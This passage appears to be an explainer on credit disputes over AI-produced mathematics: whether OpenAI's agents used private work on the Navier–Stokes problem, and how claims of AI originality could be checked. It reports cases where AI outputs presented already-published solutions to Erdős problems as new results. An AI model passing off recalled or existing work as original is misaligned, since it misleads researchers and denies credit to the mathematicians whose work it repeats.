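| Did it affect the proof? | No, for those same prompts. Otherwise, the proofs differ | No separate answer |

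OpenAI's statement that nobody accessed specific user data could be correct even if a model had trained on the same conversations with the names removed, since the mathematics would still be in them. In its September 8 post, OpenAI said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

The next day, OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger answer, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes. It said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. If that's true, it covers the August breakthrough, and so probably the most valuable material, but not the earlier months of the project or anything Alpöge entered. The two statements are consistent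 if OpenAI could trace the recent prompts but not all of the older data.

The proofs give mixed evidence about the third question. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Euler problem by very different means but used a method similar to the pair's in their Navier–Stokes proof. Both descriptions could be right, since two proofs can start from the same approach and carry it out differently.

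The shared approach also has a published source. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it before either group used it, and Buckmaster gives them much of the credit. OpenAI's agents could have learned it from their papers, either during training or by reading the stored copy of the internet. As with Thom, similarities that go beyond the published work would be much better evidence than a shared starting point.

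The rumour may have influenced the result without passing on any mathematics. News that someone has solved a problem is a good reason to spend more on it, and OpenAI says this is partly why it began working on the problem. A rumour that also mentioned an outside force would have been more useful, because it would have suggested which version of the problem to attack. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions, two requiring a proof that flows stay smooth and two requiring a proof that they break down. The time-stamped prompts could confirm this, but they couldn't show what the model had trained on. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of the prompts.

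Neither Buckmaster nor Thom claims to have proof that OpenAI used their work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reported on September 13 that there was no proof that OpenAI had trained the model on Buckmaster and Alpöge's private work. No outside audit of the logs or training data appears to have been published since, so readers still have to take OpenAI's denials on trust.

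### Can anyone test a claim of originality?

Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argued in June that outsiders can't. If a model produces a lemma, it may have reasoned its way there or repeated someone's work in new words, and nobody can tell which without seeing the training data. A claim that no evidence could refute, Mossel says, is not a scientific one. Anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should therefore publish four things:

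- the code that trained the model
- the full training data, in searchable form
- the model itself
- the complete transcript of prompts and answers

The transcript would show how much the human users contributed. Mossel also wants records of failed attempts, because without them a few successes can look more impressive than they are. Willison makes a similar point about the ten results, noting that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

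Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. The model truthfully reports that it searched for the result and found nothing, and the user then announces the result as new. Readers take the model's report about its search as a statement about where the idea came from.

Mossel's argument works better for claims about derivation than for claims about novelty. Anyone can refute a claim of novelty by finding an earlier paper, as Miller did with a search engine. But outsiders can't test the further claim that the model reached the idea without recalling it. Even open training data might not settle that, because, as Mossel acknowledges, the data could contain the idea in another formulation or language. Still, a model is very unlikely to have recalled the whole solution to a famous open problem. If a complete proof of the Navier–Stokes result had been online,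 specialists would almost certainly have known about it. The realistic question is which parts of the proof came from earlier work.

It can also be hard to tell whether a person borrowed an idea or reached it independently. Bolyai and Lobachevsky developed non-Euclidean geometry independently and published within a few years of each other. In a comment on Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Peter Shor recalls a case that looks less innocent. A mathematician described a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a paper with a similar result. The first mathematician could do little about it. Nobody can inspect a researcher's memory, but an AI company can keep a record of what its agents read and what its models trained on.

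Peter Woit proposes requiring mathematicians who use AI agents to document the prompts, the agents and the training data, much as experimental scientists describe their equipment. Another commenter objected that nobody asks human mathematicians where their ideas came from, and that a proof checked by computer is already easier to reproduce than most mathematics. But a computer check establishes only that a proof is correct, so it would give the same result if the model had copied every step.

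Literature searches for Paul Erdős's problems show what people can find out without the training data. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand of these problems, and "open" there means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems, but it had found solutions already in print. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* mentions that a recent proof from the company Axiom Math also turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

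Problem 728, which is about when some factorials divide others, fared better. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved it in January 2026. Terence Tao reported that searches had found similar results with similar proofs, but not the result itself. So the theorem was probably new, though the method probably wasn't. If a quarter of the "open" problems that models solve already had published solutions, and a search would find 80% of those, an unsuccessful search would leave about a 6% chance that a solution had already been published.

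Another approach is to test models on problems whose solutions have never been published. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians did this in a test called First Proof, giving AI systems ten problems they had solved in their own research. They posted encrypted solutions so that they could later show the answers already existed. Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) explains that they kept readable versions off the internet so that no model could train on them. This rules out recall of the finished proofs but not of the ideas behind them. Anyone who repeats the test should also keep the solutions out of commercial chatbots, since the September disputes involve unpublished work that had not been kept private from OpenAI.

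### The evidence, strongest first

If two kinds of evidence conflict, the one higher on this list should usually count for more, provided it addresses the question in dispute.

1. **Logs.** Complete, time-stamped records of prompts, messages, files and web pages can show what the people and agents read, as Blanchard's did for chardet. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so an auditor would have to search the records rather than read them. The search should cover published sources, such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, as well as the private work. Logs of a single project say nothing about what the model learned in training.

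2. **A search of the training data.** This can show whether the model trained on a work, and when. It should cover user chats and any data made from them. Mathematicians who suspect a company could give an independent auditor their drafts, which would tell the auditor what to look for without requiring the company to publish its data. A reworded idea could still escape the search. A match proves exposure but not derivation, and estimates of a document's influence aren't yet reliable enough to close that gap for a large model.

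3. **Dated precursors.** An earlier public paper disproves a claim of novelty, and anyone can check the date. If it appeared before the model's training cutoff, the model could have trained on it. For private work, saved drafts and chat timestamps can establish the date, but somebody still has to show that the other side had access.

4. **Comparison by experts.** They should list the steps that match and estimate how many specialists would have taken each one independently. They should also compare the disputed proof with unrelated work on the same subject, to see how much similarity is normal. Shared mistakes and unpublished details count for most. A bad write-up can make all this difficult. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, found the crucial step of another of the ten proofs buried deep in the paper with little explanation, and asked whether other experts recognized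 the calculations.

5. **The model's own account.** A model that names a particular paper gives investigators something to check, and its claim may turn out to be right. A model that says it found no earlier work has reported only the result of a search. A narrative of how it reached the proof, even an accurate one, covers only the reasoning that it wrote down.
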